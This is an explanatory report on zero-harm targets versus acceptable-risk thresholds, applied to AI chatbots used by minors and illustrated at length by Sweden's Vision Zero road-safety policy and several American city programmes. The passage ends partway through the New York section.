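# Zero-harm targets and acceptable-risk thresholds for AI products used by minors

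## Zero-harm targets, risk thresholds and children's use of AI

A zero-harm target is a commitment that no death or serious harm of a stated kind is acceptable. An acceptable-risk threshold is a stated level of risk below which a product or activity may go ahead. Governments and employers have run safety programmes on both principles for decades. Sweden's Vision Zero aims for no deaths or serious injuries on the roads, while under British safety law employers must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The same choice now arises for AI chatbots used by people under 18.

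American legislators were considering nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, and several more in Congress, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes most bans and age checks. *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), from the United Nations children's agency, UNICEF, calls for governments to regulate before harm occurs rather than react to it, a goal that leaves open how much risk the rules should prevent.

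### Harm, risk and residual risk

Harm is damage to a person's life, health or development. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. When people repeat an activity, the expected number of harms is the chance of harm on each occasion multiplied by the number of occasions. A rule can therefore lower the total by making each occasion safer or by limiting how often the activity happens.

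Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A gate at the top of the stairs makes a toddler's fall much less likely, but the toddler could still fall if somebody leaves the gate open, and that remaining chance is residual risk. Nearly every safeguard leaves some residual risk. A threshold sets the level at which the people in charge may stop reducing it. A zero-harm target sets no such level, though they may still have to open a road or release an app while some risk remains.

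People disagree about what counts as harm. ITIF calls it subjective and warns that a company facing a vague legal duty may block helpful material on mental health, eating disorders or sexuality along with dangerous material. A teenager who then finds a worse answer elsewhere is worse off, but the company's safety figures would not include that loss. This is an example of risk transfer, in which lowering one risk raises another or moves the risk to a place where nobody counts it.

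### Forms of zero and forms of threshold

"Zero" covers several quite different commitments, and so does "acceptable".

| Form | What it does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero as aspiration | Gives a direction, with no date or penalty | A swimming club's motto is that no child should come to harm in its pool |
| Zero as dated goal | Names the year by which the count must be nil | A school promises no serious playground injuries by 2030 |
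| Zero as legal prohibition | Makes a single breach unlawful | A shop may not sell a child even one packet of cigarettes |
| Zero as condition of sale | Keeps a product out until the seller shows that a hazard is absent | A school canteen takes only snacks that the supplier certifies free of nuts |
| Zero by exclusion | Keeps the people at risk away from the product | A fairground turns small children away from the roller coaster |
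| Threshold as numerical limit | Permits anything below a number | Most American states let people drive with less than 0.08% alcohol in the blood |
| Threshold as test of reasonableness | Requires the care that a sensible person would take | A shopkeeper must mop up a spill reasonably soon |
| Threshold as pass mark | Sets a score to reach in a test | A British driving examiner passes a learner who makes up to 15 minor faults |

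Real rules mix these approaches. The British driving test allows a learner 15 minor faults but only passes those with no serious ones, so it combines a threshold for small errors with a zero target for serious errors. Exclusion is the odd one out, because a fairground that excludes small children has a perfect record for them only because they are absent, and that record doesn't show where they went instead.

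Chatbot legislation already takes several of these forms. The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would exclude minors by requiring companies to verify the age of every companion chatbot user. (A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many sessions.) Other federal bills would require online services to design their features to prevent and mitigate harm to minors, which is close to a test of reasonableness. Utah's law on mental-health chatbots uses a human comparison, requiring that a chatbot's output pose no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist does. ITIF approves of the Utah rule and objects to the other two approaches. The Utah test is attractive because it compares the chatbot with what a patient would otherwise get, but to meet it, a developer has to estimate two risks,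 and the risk of ordinary therapy is no easier to establish than the chatbot's.

### Three questions for every rule

The same three questions apply to any of these rules, whether the subject is a road or a chatbot.

A rule's effect depends on how people respond to it. The same target can lead one manager to remove a hazard and another to discourage people from reporting injuries. A threshold can push a careless firm to meet the minimum while giving a careful one no reason to exceed it. ITIF's worry about blocked mental-health material is a similar prediction about how a company's lawyers would respond to a vague duty, whatever legislators meant by it.

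An outcome measure counts harms that happened, such as deaths or injuries. A process measure tracks safeguards or conditions in place, such as the share of roads with barriers or, under California's chatbot law, the number of times a company referred users to a crisis service. A third measure, used for chatbots, is the violation rate, which is the share of responses or conversations that break a stated safety rule. A broken rule is a failure of the product but may not have hurt anyone, so the violation rate falls between an outcome measure and a process measure.

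When a zero-harm target is an aspiration, often nobody is held responsible for failing to meet it. When it is a prohibition, the seller has to answer in court. When it is met by excluding children from the product, responsibility can shift to the child who gave a false birthday or the parent who did not notice, so it matters a good deal whether the law allows that shift.

### How many minors use chatbots

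The newest American figures come from a survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation that rates media for families. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), the organisation's own account of the results, reports that 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Among children aged 9 to 12, 26% used one at least weekly, as did 47% of teenagers. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but that limit has plainly failed to keep younger children out.

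Common Sense Media's earlier survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covered 1,204 children in March and found that 67% had used a chatbot at least once, rising from 58% at ages 9 to 12 to 77% at 16 and 17. The difference between that 58% and the "almost half" of 9-to-12-year-olds in the organisation's October publication is not evidence of a decline, because the later survey covered free time only, and 44% of the children who used AI in March did so on a school computer or tablet.

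Other surveys found similar rates of use. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025, in which 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked about AI of every kind, and its *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 56% of those aged 8 to 17 used it.

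Estimates of emotional use are much less consistent. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. In the March survey, 37% of the children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, found that nearly three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. The questions differ, and the foundation's 5,500 students all came from schools enrolled in its own programmes, so its figure should not be treated as a national estimate. Even the lowest estimate, 12%, would be a very large number of children.

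### The harms at issue

Four kinds of harm dominate the debate: self-harm, sexual content, emotional dependence and bad advice.

Self-harm is the gravest risk. Lawsuits in the United States allege that chatbots contributed to the deaths or severe injuries of children who had long involvement with them. A chatbot can also fail by not telling a child where to find help. Of the children in the March survey who had discussed their feelings with AI, 61% had never received information from a chatbot about where to find mental-health support. Many of those conversations may have needed no referral, such as those about a quarrel with a friend. But even among the children who often or sometimes felt lonely, only 48% had received such information.

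17% of young chatbot users told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had said or shown something that "wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age". The question did not single out sexual material and left each child to judge what counted. Only a third of the 17% had told a trusted adult, so a company or regulator relying on complaints would miss most of these incidents.

Emotional dependence is harder to establish. Of the children who used AI every day, 42% said that a month without it would be hard, compared with 20% of all young users. Daily users were also more likely to feel lonely at least some of the time (54%, compared with 33% of children who used AI rarely or never). In the Jed Foundation's research, students who turned to AI in distress had poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts. These findings don't establish that AI use is the cause. Kayla Anderson, who led the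 foundation's research, says in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that students already in distress may be more likely to turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks, based on preliminary data, that the effect may go in both directions.

Bad advice from AI matters because many children ask it for advice. In the March survey, 57% of young AI users had asked about their health or body, and 27% of daily users would ask a chatbot such a question before asking any person. Only 35% of all the children surveyed knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. The World Economic Forum's *How to design safer digital systems for children* (2026) notes that fluent, fast answers can seem authoritative to a child.

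Sexual messages and dependence on an AI product need different measures. A reviewer can find a sexual message to a 12-year-old in a single transcript, but dependence may build up over months of conversations that would each pass inspection, in which case a violation rate would not capture it.

### Why risk policy treats children differently

Adults often take risks on their own behalf. Someone who buys a motorcycle has heard that motorcycles are dangerous, can weigh the pleasure against the danger, and will bear much of the harm if they crash. Policy often permits that choice. Each of these reasons for permitting it is weaker when the person taking the risk is a child.

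Consent is the first difficulty. Courts generally will not hold a ten-year-old to a contract, and a child's agreement to the terms of service should carry no more weight, particularly when the child does not know what the product can get wrong.

Minors also differ from adults in their development. According to ITIF, children generally do not fully develop deductive reasoning or a grasp of long-term consequences until about 15 or 16, and younger children more easily mistake the imaginary for the real. The World Economic Forum adds that children have weaker impulse control and less understanding of opaque systems and persuasive design. The same evidence is a reason not to treat all minors alike, since a 17-year-old is much closer to an adult than to a nine-year-old.

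Children also rely on others to choose for them, often people who lack the facts. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while about half of parents said their teenager did. In the March survey, 44% of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely.

ITIF accepts that children differ from adults but still opposes bans. It argues that parents should have good controls, because families vary and a feature that harms one child may help another. It also notes that shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and that a safe chatbot could be better than nothing for their children. The argument about benefits is serious, because it shows that excluding children has drawbacks. The argument for parental controls is weaker, because controls do not help when parents do not know that their child uses the product.

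### A running example, with invented figures

Imagine a chatbot with 10 million users under 18. Each holds 50 conversations a month, which makes 500 million conversations in all. The company forbids certain outputs to minors outright, and its model produces one such prohibited output per 10 million conversations. Every number here is invented. The monthly count is then:

500,000,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000,000) = 50 prohibited outputs

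The same incidents can be truthfully described in three ways. The company can announce that 99.99999% of conversations were free of prohibited outputs, and a newspaper can report about 600 incidents a year. If no child encounters more than one, a parent can divide the incidents by the number of children and work out that a given child's chance of encountering one over the year is about 1 in 17,000.

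A month with no incidents is out of reach at this rate. If failures occur independently, the chance of one is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10²². For a 95% chance of a clean month the company would need a rate of one in 10 billion, a thousand times lower. (Real failures may cluster, for instance after a faulty update, which would bring more quiet months and some much worse ones.)

The same arithmetic limits what testing can show. After *n* trials without a failure, a standard statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. A million test conversations without a failure would therefore still be compatible with up to 1,500 prohibited outputs a month. The company would need about 30 million tests without a failure to show that the rate is no worse than one in 10 million, and those tests would have to resemble what children type.

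Counting injuries instead does not solve the measurement problem. If one prohibited output in a hundred leads to serious harm, the expected number of children seriously harmed is six a year, and chance alone would move the yearly count between about two and eleven. A company that halved the risk could still see the count rise the following year.

Finally, suppose the company gives up on the rate and excludes minors. It introduces age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor), and one child in ten gets past it. A million children remain and have 50 million conversations a month. At the old rate, they would encounter five prohibited outputs a month, and probably more if the chatbot treats them as adults and relaxes its safeguards. The company would record none of these outputs as involving a child.

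## Sweden's Vision Zero for road deaths

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament voted unanimously for Vision Zero (*Nollvisionen*). Its goal of no deaths or serious injuries is an aspiration with no deadline, but later governments added dated targets. Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to 203 in 2025, the latest full year. The 2025 total was the lowest since the Second World War, according to *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official statistics from Trafikanalys, the government's transport-analysis agency.

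### The ethical premise and who is responsible

The bill behind the vote started from the moral claim that a preventable death or serious injury on the road is never acceptable. Until then, Swedish planners had relied heavily on cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on each death avoided and compares it with the money and travel time needed to avoid it. Once saving another life would cost more than the value assigned to it, the remaining deaths are optimal in the economist's sense. Under Vision Zero, no number of deaths is optimal. Planners may still compromise between safety and mobility, but they have to treat each compromise as temporary and revisit it.

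Claes Tingvall, the road-safety official who did most to shape Vision Zero, wrote in 1997 that society must always take an opportunity to save life unless a more cost-effective measure would bring the same benefit. On that reading, policymakers may use cost to choose between measures but not to justify doing nothing.

Vision Zero gives ultimate responsibility for road safety to "system designers", meaning the authorities that build and run roads and the companies that make vehicles. Crash investigators had long attributed about 95% of crashes to mistakes by road users, and authorities had concluded that drivers needed better training and more policing. Vision Zero accepts that figure but also treats road design as a cause of deaths. If a driver drifts across the centre line and someone dies, the driver caused the crash, but the missing barrier is also a cause of the death, and building a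 barrier is far easier than ensuring that no driver ever drifts. Road users must still obey the rules, but if they fail to, through ignorance, carelessness or inability, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths.

This responsibility is mostly moral. Swedish governments considered writing it into law between 1997 and 2009. Belin and Tillgren (2012) report that support was unanimous while the vision was abstract, but broke down once road administrators saw that they would carry the costs while all road users shared the benefits. The government declined to legislate, though an EU directive imposed some duties on the operators of the main trans-European roads. Elsewhere, an authority that leaves a dangerous road as it is faces no penalty under Vision Zero comparable to a driver's fine for speeding.

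### From the body to the speed limit to the barrier

The engineering starts from how much force a human body can survive. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 50 km/h carries nearly three times the energy of the same car at 30 km/h. Tingvall and the Australian researcher Narelle Haworth turned this into a set of maximum speeds in 1999, assuming well-designed cars and occupants who wear seat belts:

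- 30 km/h where a car could hit a pedestrian
- 50 km/h where cars could hit each other side-on, as at a junction
- 70 km/h where cars could meet head-on
- 100 km/h or more where neither a side-on nor a head-on collision is possible

A planner who applies these figures identifies the most dangerous type of crash a road permits. The planner can then lower the speed limit to the survivable level or rebuild the road so that this type of crash cannot happen. An undivided country road with a 90 km/h limit needs one of these changes, because two cars could collide head-on at well above 70 km/h.

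Sweden has used both remedies. The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Report 2021* describes a programme to lower the limit from 90 to 80 km/h on about 2,200 km of road, and to install a median barrier on about 400 km more and raise the limit there to 100 km/h. Both changes follow the same principle, but 80 km/h on an undivided road is still above the 70 km/h that Tingvall and Haworth thought acceptable where head-on crashes can happen, so the lower limit is a compromise between safety and travel time.

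The barrier is usually part of a "2+1 road". Engineers mark three lanes on a road that used to have two lanes and wide shoulders, and the two directions take turns using the middle lane for overtaking. A steel-cable fence separates the two directions. The new layout often fits on the existing surface, so it costs far less than a motorway. Sweden opened its first such road in 1998.

Anna Vadeby of VTI, Sweden's road research institute, estimated in 2016 that converting narrower roads to this design halved the number of people killed or seriously injured, and cut it by 63% on the stretches between junctions. The total number of injury crashes fell by only 21%. This fits the theory, since a barrier turns a head-on collision into a scrape against a cable. Roundabouts similarly tend to produce more collisions than traffic lights, but at lower speeds and with fewer deaths.

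Under a widely used Swedish rule of thumb, deaths vary with the fourth power of average speed. If traffic slowed by 5%, deaths would fall to 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of their former level. Vadeby and her colleague Åsa Forsman found about 14 fewer deaths a year on the rural roads where an earlier review had lowered the limit from 90 to 80 km/h.

Rizzi, Fredriksson and Krafft (2023), in *Government Status Report, Sweden 2023*, tested the diagnosis behind Vision Zero on fatal crashes from 2016 to 2018. In up to 69% of the deaths, someone made a mistake and the crash was more violent than the victim's protection could handle. Up to 26% of those killed would have survived with a seat belt or helmet, and up to 18% had deliberately and seriously broken the rules, usually by severe speeding. The investigators counted minor speeding as a mistake, which enlarges the first group and favours the policy's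 emphasis on design. Even so, extreme behaviour accounts for a fairly small share of the deaths.

### Thresholds inside a zero target

The survivable speeds work as acceptable-risk thresholds, although the programme doesn't call them that, and it has several others. One is part of the definition of serious injury, which in Swedish prevention work means a permanent medical impairment of at least 1%. Losing the outer joint of a ring finger counts as a 2% impairment, so it is a serious injury, but a broken leg that heals completely is not.

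The choice of safety measures also depends on traffic volume. In the long-term plan that Rizzi and colleagues describe, an undivided road with a speed limit of 80 km/h or more gets a barrier if it carries over 2,000 vehicles a day. A quieter road gets speed cameras, rumble strips along the centre line and a speed limit of at most 80 km/h. Drivers' bodies can withstand the same crash forces on both roads, but each kilometre of barrier would save more lives on the busier one, which is a cost-benefit consideration.

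The plan also leaves residual risk. Rizzi and colleagues modelled a Sweden in 2050 in which every driver is sober and within the speed limit, everyone wears a belt or helmet, and the authorities have made all the planned road improvements. About 35 people a year would still die. The researchers calculate that if road users were as safe as train passengers are now, about five a year would die, and they suggest that figure as one interpretation of the EU's aim of moving "close to zero". They did not model any extra benefit from self-driving cars.

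### The interim targets

| Target year | Baseline | Maximum deaths allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 537 (1996) | about 270 | 471: missed |
| 2020 | about 440 (average of 2006–08) | 220 | 204: met |
| 2030 | 266 (average of 2017–19) | 133 | 203 in 2025: behind schedule |

Sweden missed the first target by about 200 deaths. It met the 2020 target in a year when the pandemic reduced traffic, although the 2019 total of 221 had already come within one death of it. The official figure has also systematically excluded suicides since 2010, a change made after the baseline years. Suicides average 28 a year on Swedish roads, and adding that average back would bring the 2020 total to about 232, above the target.

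Sweden also missed the EU's stricter 2020 target, which was to halve road deaths from the 2010 level. That meant no more than 133 deaths in Sweden.

| Year | 1997 | 2000 | 2007 | 2010 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 541 | 591 | 471 | 266 | 324 | 221 | 204 | 210 | 227 | 229 | 213 | 203 |

Deaths have hardly changed since 2020. Trafikanalys' *Måluppföljningens indikatorer och mått 2026* (2026), the agency's yearly check on transport targets, reports that deaths have fallen by an average of 3.4% a year since the baseline and would need to fall by 8.6% a year to reach 133. Those figures use a preliminary count of 208 deaths for 2025. With the final count of 203, the required fall is about 8.1% a year, still more than twice the pace so far. In August 2025, after one good year, the agency's *Follow-up of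 transport policy objectives 2025* (2025) had called the halving realistic if the trend continued.

The target also depends on the baseline. The years 2017 to 2019 include 2018, when deaths jumped to 324. Half of the 2019 figure alone would be 110, which is the EU-level goal for Sweden shown in the Swedish Transport Administration's summary *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025).

Sweden also aims to cut serious road injuries by at least 25% by 2030, and whether it is on track depends on the data source. Police recorded 1,529 severe injuries in 2025, already below the 1,605 that a 25% cut would require. Trafikanalys does not trust that result, because the police have had serious problems with injury reporting since 2013 and gave the task low priority. The estimate used in prevention work, which counts people with lasting impairment, was about 5,000 in 2025. That was 5% more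 than the year before and well above the target path, according to the minutes of the national road-safety group (Mörk (2026), in *GNS möte nr 2 2026*). Another 2,700 or so pedestrians were seriously injured in falls on streets and pavements, which the road-accident total excludes.

### Management by objectives

After the failure in 2007, the government asked for an explanation and a new approach, and the present system came out of that review, as Mattsson explains in *The importance of cycling safety strategies and setting targets*. Officials call this system management by objectives. Agencies cannot directly halve the number of deaths, but they can change the conditions that cause them, so the system sets targets for conditions that research links to deaths and injuries.

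Each year a group of analysts gathers the figures on deaths, injuries and conditions and publishes a report. The organisations involved then discuss it at a conference, and selected ones agree on priorities for the next round, according to the Swedish Transport Administration's *Management by Objectives*. Some of the process measures that Rizzi and colleagues list are:

| Condition | Level in 2020 | Level needed by 2030 |
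|---|---|---|
| Traffic within the speed limit on national roads | 49% | 80% |
| Traffic on divided roads, where the limit is 90 km/h or more | 85% | 96% |
| Urban roads with a limit of 30 or 40 km/h | 65% | 99% |
| Car occupants wearing seat belts | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| Cyclists wearing helmets | 47% | 80% |
| Traffic with sober drivers | 99.8% | 99.9% |

These measures are useful partly because deaths are now few enough for chance to affect the yearly count noticeably. With an expected total of 200, chance alone would move the count between about 172 and 228, so the fall from 213 deaths in 2024 to 203 in 2025 is weak evidence of progress. The share of traffic on divided roads is much steadier, and the road authority can use it to decide what to build next.

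Sweden met its 2020 target for road deaths but missed its target for compliance with speed limits. Only 49% of traffic on national roads kept to the limit, about the same share as in 1996 and well below the goal of 80%. ITF considers better compliance the change that could save the most lives. Rizzi and colleagues attribute much of the success in 2020 to other factors, including safer cars, divided roads, seat belts and lower average speeds.

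Sweden also counts organisations' promises to act, which is a weaker kind of process measure. *Road Safety Action Plan 2022–2025* (Malmström and Tunmarker, 2023) reports that a first action plan listed 111 measures by 14 organisations, and that 90 of them were on schedule or complete at the final check. The 2022–2025 plan has 250 measures by 33 organisations, and its successor for 2026 to 2030 has 300 by 38. Deaths stayed close to 200 throughout. Many of the promises have no number attached, partly because the organisations cannot be sure of their budgets several years ahead. Targets for road conditions are harder to meet on paper alone, and the group acknowledged in its May 2026 minutes that the rate of construction now needed to meet them is difficult to achieve in practice.

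*Effectiveness of road safety targets*, a study for Britain's Department for Transport, recommends much the same structure, keeping the prevention of all deaths and serious injuries as the ultimate goal, with numerical targets for 2030 and a set of intermediate targets beneath it.

### How much of the fall is due to Vision Zero

Annual deaths fell by 62% between 1997 and 2025, but they had already been falling for three decades, from a peak of 1,313 in both 1965 and 1966. The average decline was 2.8% a year from 1966 to 1997 and 3.4% a year from 1997 to 2025. If the 2025 figure included an average number of suicides, the later rate would be 3.0%, almost the same as the earlier one. Deaths also rose in the first years of the policy, from 541 in 1997 to 591 in 2000.

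The record looks better when deaths are measured against the amount of driving. ITF gives 12.0 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres in 1990, 8.5 in 2000 and 2.6 in 2019. The rate fell by 3.4% a year in the 1990s and about 6% a year afterwards, or 4.4% if the later period ends with the bad year of 2018. So the decline probably sped up somewhat after 2000, which would fit a policy that needed several years to rebuild roads.

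Safer cars explain part of the fall in Sweden's road deaths. Anders Kullgren of the insurer Folksam told the national road-safety group in 2026 that better crash protection had cut the risk of death by 85% since the 1980s. By his figures, airbags reduce the risk of injury in a frontal collision by 60 to 70%, and automatic braking prevents about 40% of collisions with other cars. Vision Zero contributed a little to these improvements, because Sweden and nine other countries use Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, to push manufacturers to exceed the legal minimum. But drivers across Europe bought the same cars, whatever their governments' policy on road deaths. Cyclists get less protection from these advances, and their deaths in Sweden have not fallen over the past fifteen years.

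Great Britain is a useful comparison because it had no national zero target. Its road deaths fell by almost half, from about 3,600 in 1997 to 1,850 in 2010, and Sweden's fell by about half over the same period. For most of that time Britain had numerical targets for reducing casualties. It then had no national targets for more than a decade, until January 2026, and progress slowed, according to Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025*. This suggests that having a measurable target with a deadline may matter more than whether the final goal is zero. But Britain is only one case, and spending on roads and policing also changed after 2010.

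Sweden had the lowest road death rate in the EU in 2025, at 20 per million inhabitants, ahead of Denmark at 23, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*. But while deaths across the EU fell by 15% between 2019 and 2025, according to ETSC's *20th Annual Road Safety Performance Index (PIN Report)* (2026), Sweden's fell by only 8%, from an unusually low 2019 total. In Norway, which has its own zero vision, deaths rose from 87 to 111 in 2025, according to MojaNorwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years. Tragic accident statistics for 2025*.

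The evidence is strongest for individual measures such as median barriers, which save lives and which Vision Zero gave Sweden a reason to install widely on ordinary country roads. The evidence that the zero target itself lowered total road deaths is much weaker, because deaths were already falling, and safer cars and the use of numerical targets could also have reduced them.

Road deaths per inhabitant have fallen in every age group, most steeply among children aged 7 to 14. Under-18s made up about 12% of road deaths in the late 1980s and about 5% over the past decade. None of the nine under-18s killed in 2025 was in a car, lorry or bus.

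### Can an unattainable goal be rational?

Some Swedish local authorities objected from the start that zero was unrealistic. When VTI researchers interviewed 20 municipal politicians in 2005, most thought the vision important but unachievable. The objection draws on a common management rule that goals should be attainable, because people stop trying when they know they will fail. Critics make this objection most strongly against company programmes that promise zero harm at work.

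The Swedish philosophers Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson replied in *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?* (2007) that a goal is useful if it guides and motivates people. To do that, it only has to be approachable, meaning that people can get closer to it. Political movements have pursued freedom and justice for centuries without expecting to fully achieve them. The paper also distinguishes three ways a goal can be precise, which are to specify the direction of change, how far it should go and a deadline. Vision Zero specifies the direction and the extent but no deadline.

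Psychological research has found that harder goals generally produce more effort, provided people are committed to them and can make progress, but that a very large gap between goal and performance can lead to resignation. In Sweden, the failure of 2007 led to a better management system, which is evidence against the prediction that people would give up. The interim targets probably helped, because they set a date, which the overall goal lacks, and officials can reach them.

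In 2005, the Norwegian researcher Beate Elvebakk saw little practical difference between wanting to eliminate serious accidents and wanting to reduce them as far as possible, because either way people can only do their best. Defenders of Vision Zero answer that it matters whether governments compromise before or after setting the goal. Governments usually decide what level of unemployment is compatible with their other aims and make that the goal. For manslaughter, they aim for none and then accept that police budgets are limited. When the goal is zero, the remaining deaths stay on the agenda as failures. This changes how officials must justify themselves, although a road authority with a fixed budget may build the same barriers under either approach.

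### Cost and liberty

Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road-safety researcher, argued in 1999 that eliminating traffic deaths could be so expensive that it would increase deaths overall. He reasoned that richer populations live longer, so a policy that costs more than it returns shortens lives by making a country poorer. He later concluded that Sweden and Norway would save more lives on the road if they chose measures through cost-benefit analysis.

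The usual reply is to question the link between income and death. Money spent on barriers becomes somebody's wages, so the cost of a regulation is not the same as a loss of national income. Longevity also depends on how equally a country shares its income, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many deaths a given economic loss would cause. This is a good answer to Elvik's claim about general mortality, but it does not address his simpler point that money spent on a quiet road cannot also buy a barrier on a busy one.

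In practice, Sweden largely accepts that point, as the limit of 2,000 vehicles a day shows. Its official economists also still value deaths in money. They put the cost of road crashes in 2017 at €13.4 billion, or 2.6% of national income, using estimates of what people would pay to avoid the risk. British safety law explicitly requires a comparison with cost, through the ALARP test. The comparison is less visible in Sweden, so it is harder for the public to see how much additional safety the authorities have decided not to pay for.

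The charge of paternalism concerns measures that stop people from taking risks they have chosen. Elvebakk (2015) gives the example of the alcohol interlock, which prevents a car from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol. She argues that a driver can disobey a ban and face the penalty, but the interlock removes that choice.

Drunk drivers, however, endanger other people, and preventing harm to others is not paternalism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 1997 that alcohol played a part in about a quarter of road deaths among children under 15. When a child passenger died in a crash involving a legally drunk driver, the child was riding with that driver in nearly two-thirds of cases. The same argument applies to speed limits. It is weaker for helmets and seat belts, which mainly protect the wearer, so an adult who objects to those rules has a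 better case.

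## Vision Zero in American cities

According to Martinez's *Can Portland eliminate traffic deaths?* (2026), more than 60 American cities have adopted Vision Zero. Many also promised to reach zero by a certain date, which the Swedish parliament never did. New York, Los Angeles and the small city of Hoboken, New Jersey, took on the same goal with very different streets, budgets and legal powers.

| City | Programme began | Promised date for zero | Deaths at the start | Deaths in 2025 | Main measures |
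|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | January 2014 | 2024 | 299 (2013) | 205 | Speed cameras, a lower speed limit, street redesigns |
| Los Angeles | August 2015 | 2025 | about 186 (2015) | 290 | Signal changes, crossings, 20 miles of redesigned streets |
| Hoboken | 2019 | 2030 | 0 (2018) | 0 | 20 mph limit, wider kerbs at corners, bike lanes |

### Los Angeles

In August 2015, Los Angeles Mayor Eric Garcetti signed a directive that promised to cut traffic deaths by 20% by 2017 and to zero by 2025, according to Streetsblog California's *Mayor Signs Vision Zero Directive to End L.A. Traffic Deaths by 2025* (2015). A later action plan added a 50% cut by 2020 and made 2016 the baseline. State records show 323 deaths in 2016, so the targets were about 258 deaths in 2017 and 162 in 2020. The city recorded 284 in 2017 and 292 in 2020, then 338 in 2021, which was more than in the baseline year.

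The police count is lower than the state's, probably because the state includes deaths on freeways, which the highway patrol covers. The police count never exceeded 261 in the 2010s, according to Crosstown's *Traffic deaths in Los Angeles exceed murder total for second consecutive year* (2025). The local news site LAist reported 290 deaths for 2025 in *Once again, more people were killed in collisions on LA streets* (2026). Campaigners quoted in Linton's *Traffic Violence Victims Urge Mayor and Council to Declare Emergency* (2026) said this was 56% above the 2015 level, which implies about 186 deaths in 2015. Deaths rose another 8% in the first eight months of 2026.

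Engineers concentrated on a "High-Injury Network", the 6% of streets where 65% of pedestrian deaths and severe injuries occurred. In a presentation to councillors, the Los Angeles City Administrative Officer (2025) reported more than 7,000 safety treatments, 20 miles of redesigned streets and over $334 million allocated to road safety, but "no real reduction in traffic deaths". Many of the treatments were cheap. By 2023, for example, 1,566 junctions had signals that let pedestrians start crossing a few seconds before cars get a green light. These signals help at the crossing but do little to slow traffic between junctions, and the Swedish programme set out to control speed first.

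California law also barred the city from using speed cameras, except in a few limited cases, until October 2023. Linton (2026) reports in *L.A. City Is Installing Automated Speed Cameras* that Los Angeles planned to switch on its first cameras on 26 October 2026 and send only warnings for the first 60 days. On that schedule, the city would issue its first fines in late December 2026, about a year after its Vision Zero deadline.

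### The city's own audit

The city hired the accounting firm KPMG to evaluate the programme's first seven years. KPMG's *Vision Zero Program Independent Evaluation Report* (2023) checked 56 actions that the city had promised to finish by 2017 or 2020.

| Type of action | Promised | Finished on time | Finished late | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street changes | 24 | 2 | 19 | 3 |
| Laws and policies | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
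| Use of data | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Safety culture | 18 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| All | 56 | 3 | 27 | 26 |

The transport department and the public works bureaus eventually finished 21 of the 24 street changes. Only 9 of the other 32 actions were finished, and many of those needed the police, the mayor or the state. KPMG was also generous in marking some actions as achieved. It counted a promise to paint 180 high-visibility crossings near 50 schools, although the department had not kept track of those schools.

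KPMG blamed weak management first. Nobody had written down which agency was responsible for what, and the steering committee stopped meeting in 2018. Some projects involved several departments and had no lead agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An audit of L.A.’s program to fix deadly streets* (2025). KPMG was the first to measure progress against the action plan, eight years into the programme, whereas Swedish analysts publish such figures every year. Four of the programme's budget accounts had between 56% and 73% of their money unspent.

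Politics and policing came next. Each of the 15 council members has considerable power to block projects in their own district, and members vetoed several. The police had up to 28% fewer officers available for traffic duty than three years earlier, though the whole force had shrunk by only 9%. Traffic citations and drink-driving arrests fell.

These findings explain the unfinished actions better than they explain the deaths. KPMG also surveyed ten other cities with Vision Zero programmes. Eight had a central management office like the one it recommended to Los Angeles, but most of the ten still reported rising deaths. Traffic deaths rose nationwide in the early 2020s, so a well-run programme in Los Angeles might have failed too, though perhaps less badly, since LAist reports that the city's death rate grew faster than the national rate.

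### New York

New York pledged in 2014 to eliminate traffic deaths by 2024, according to CTPS, the transport planning staff for the Boston region. The city lowered its default speed limit from 30 to 25 mph in 2014. It also built a large network of speed cameras around schools as the state legislature gradually raised the number of camera zones it allowed from 20 to 750.

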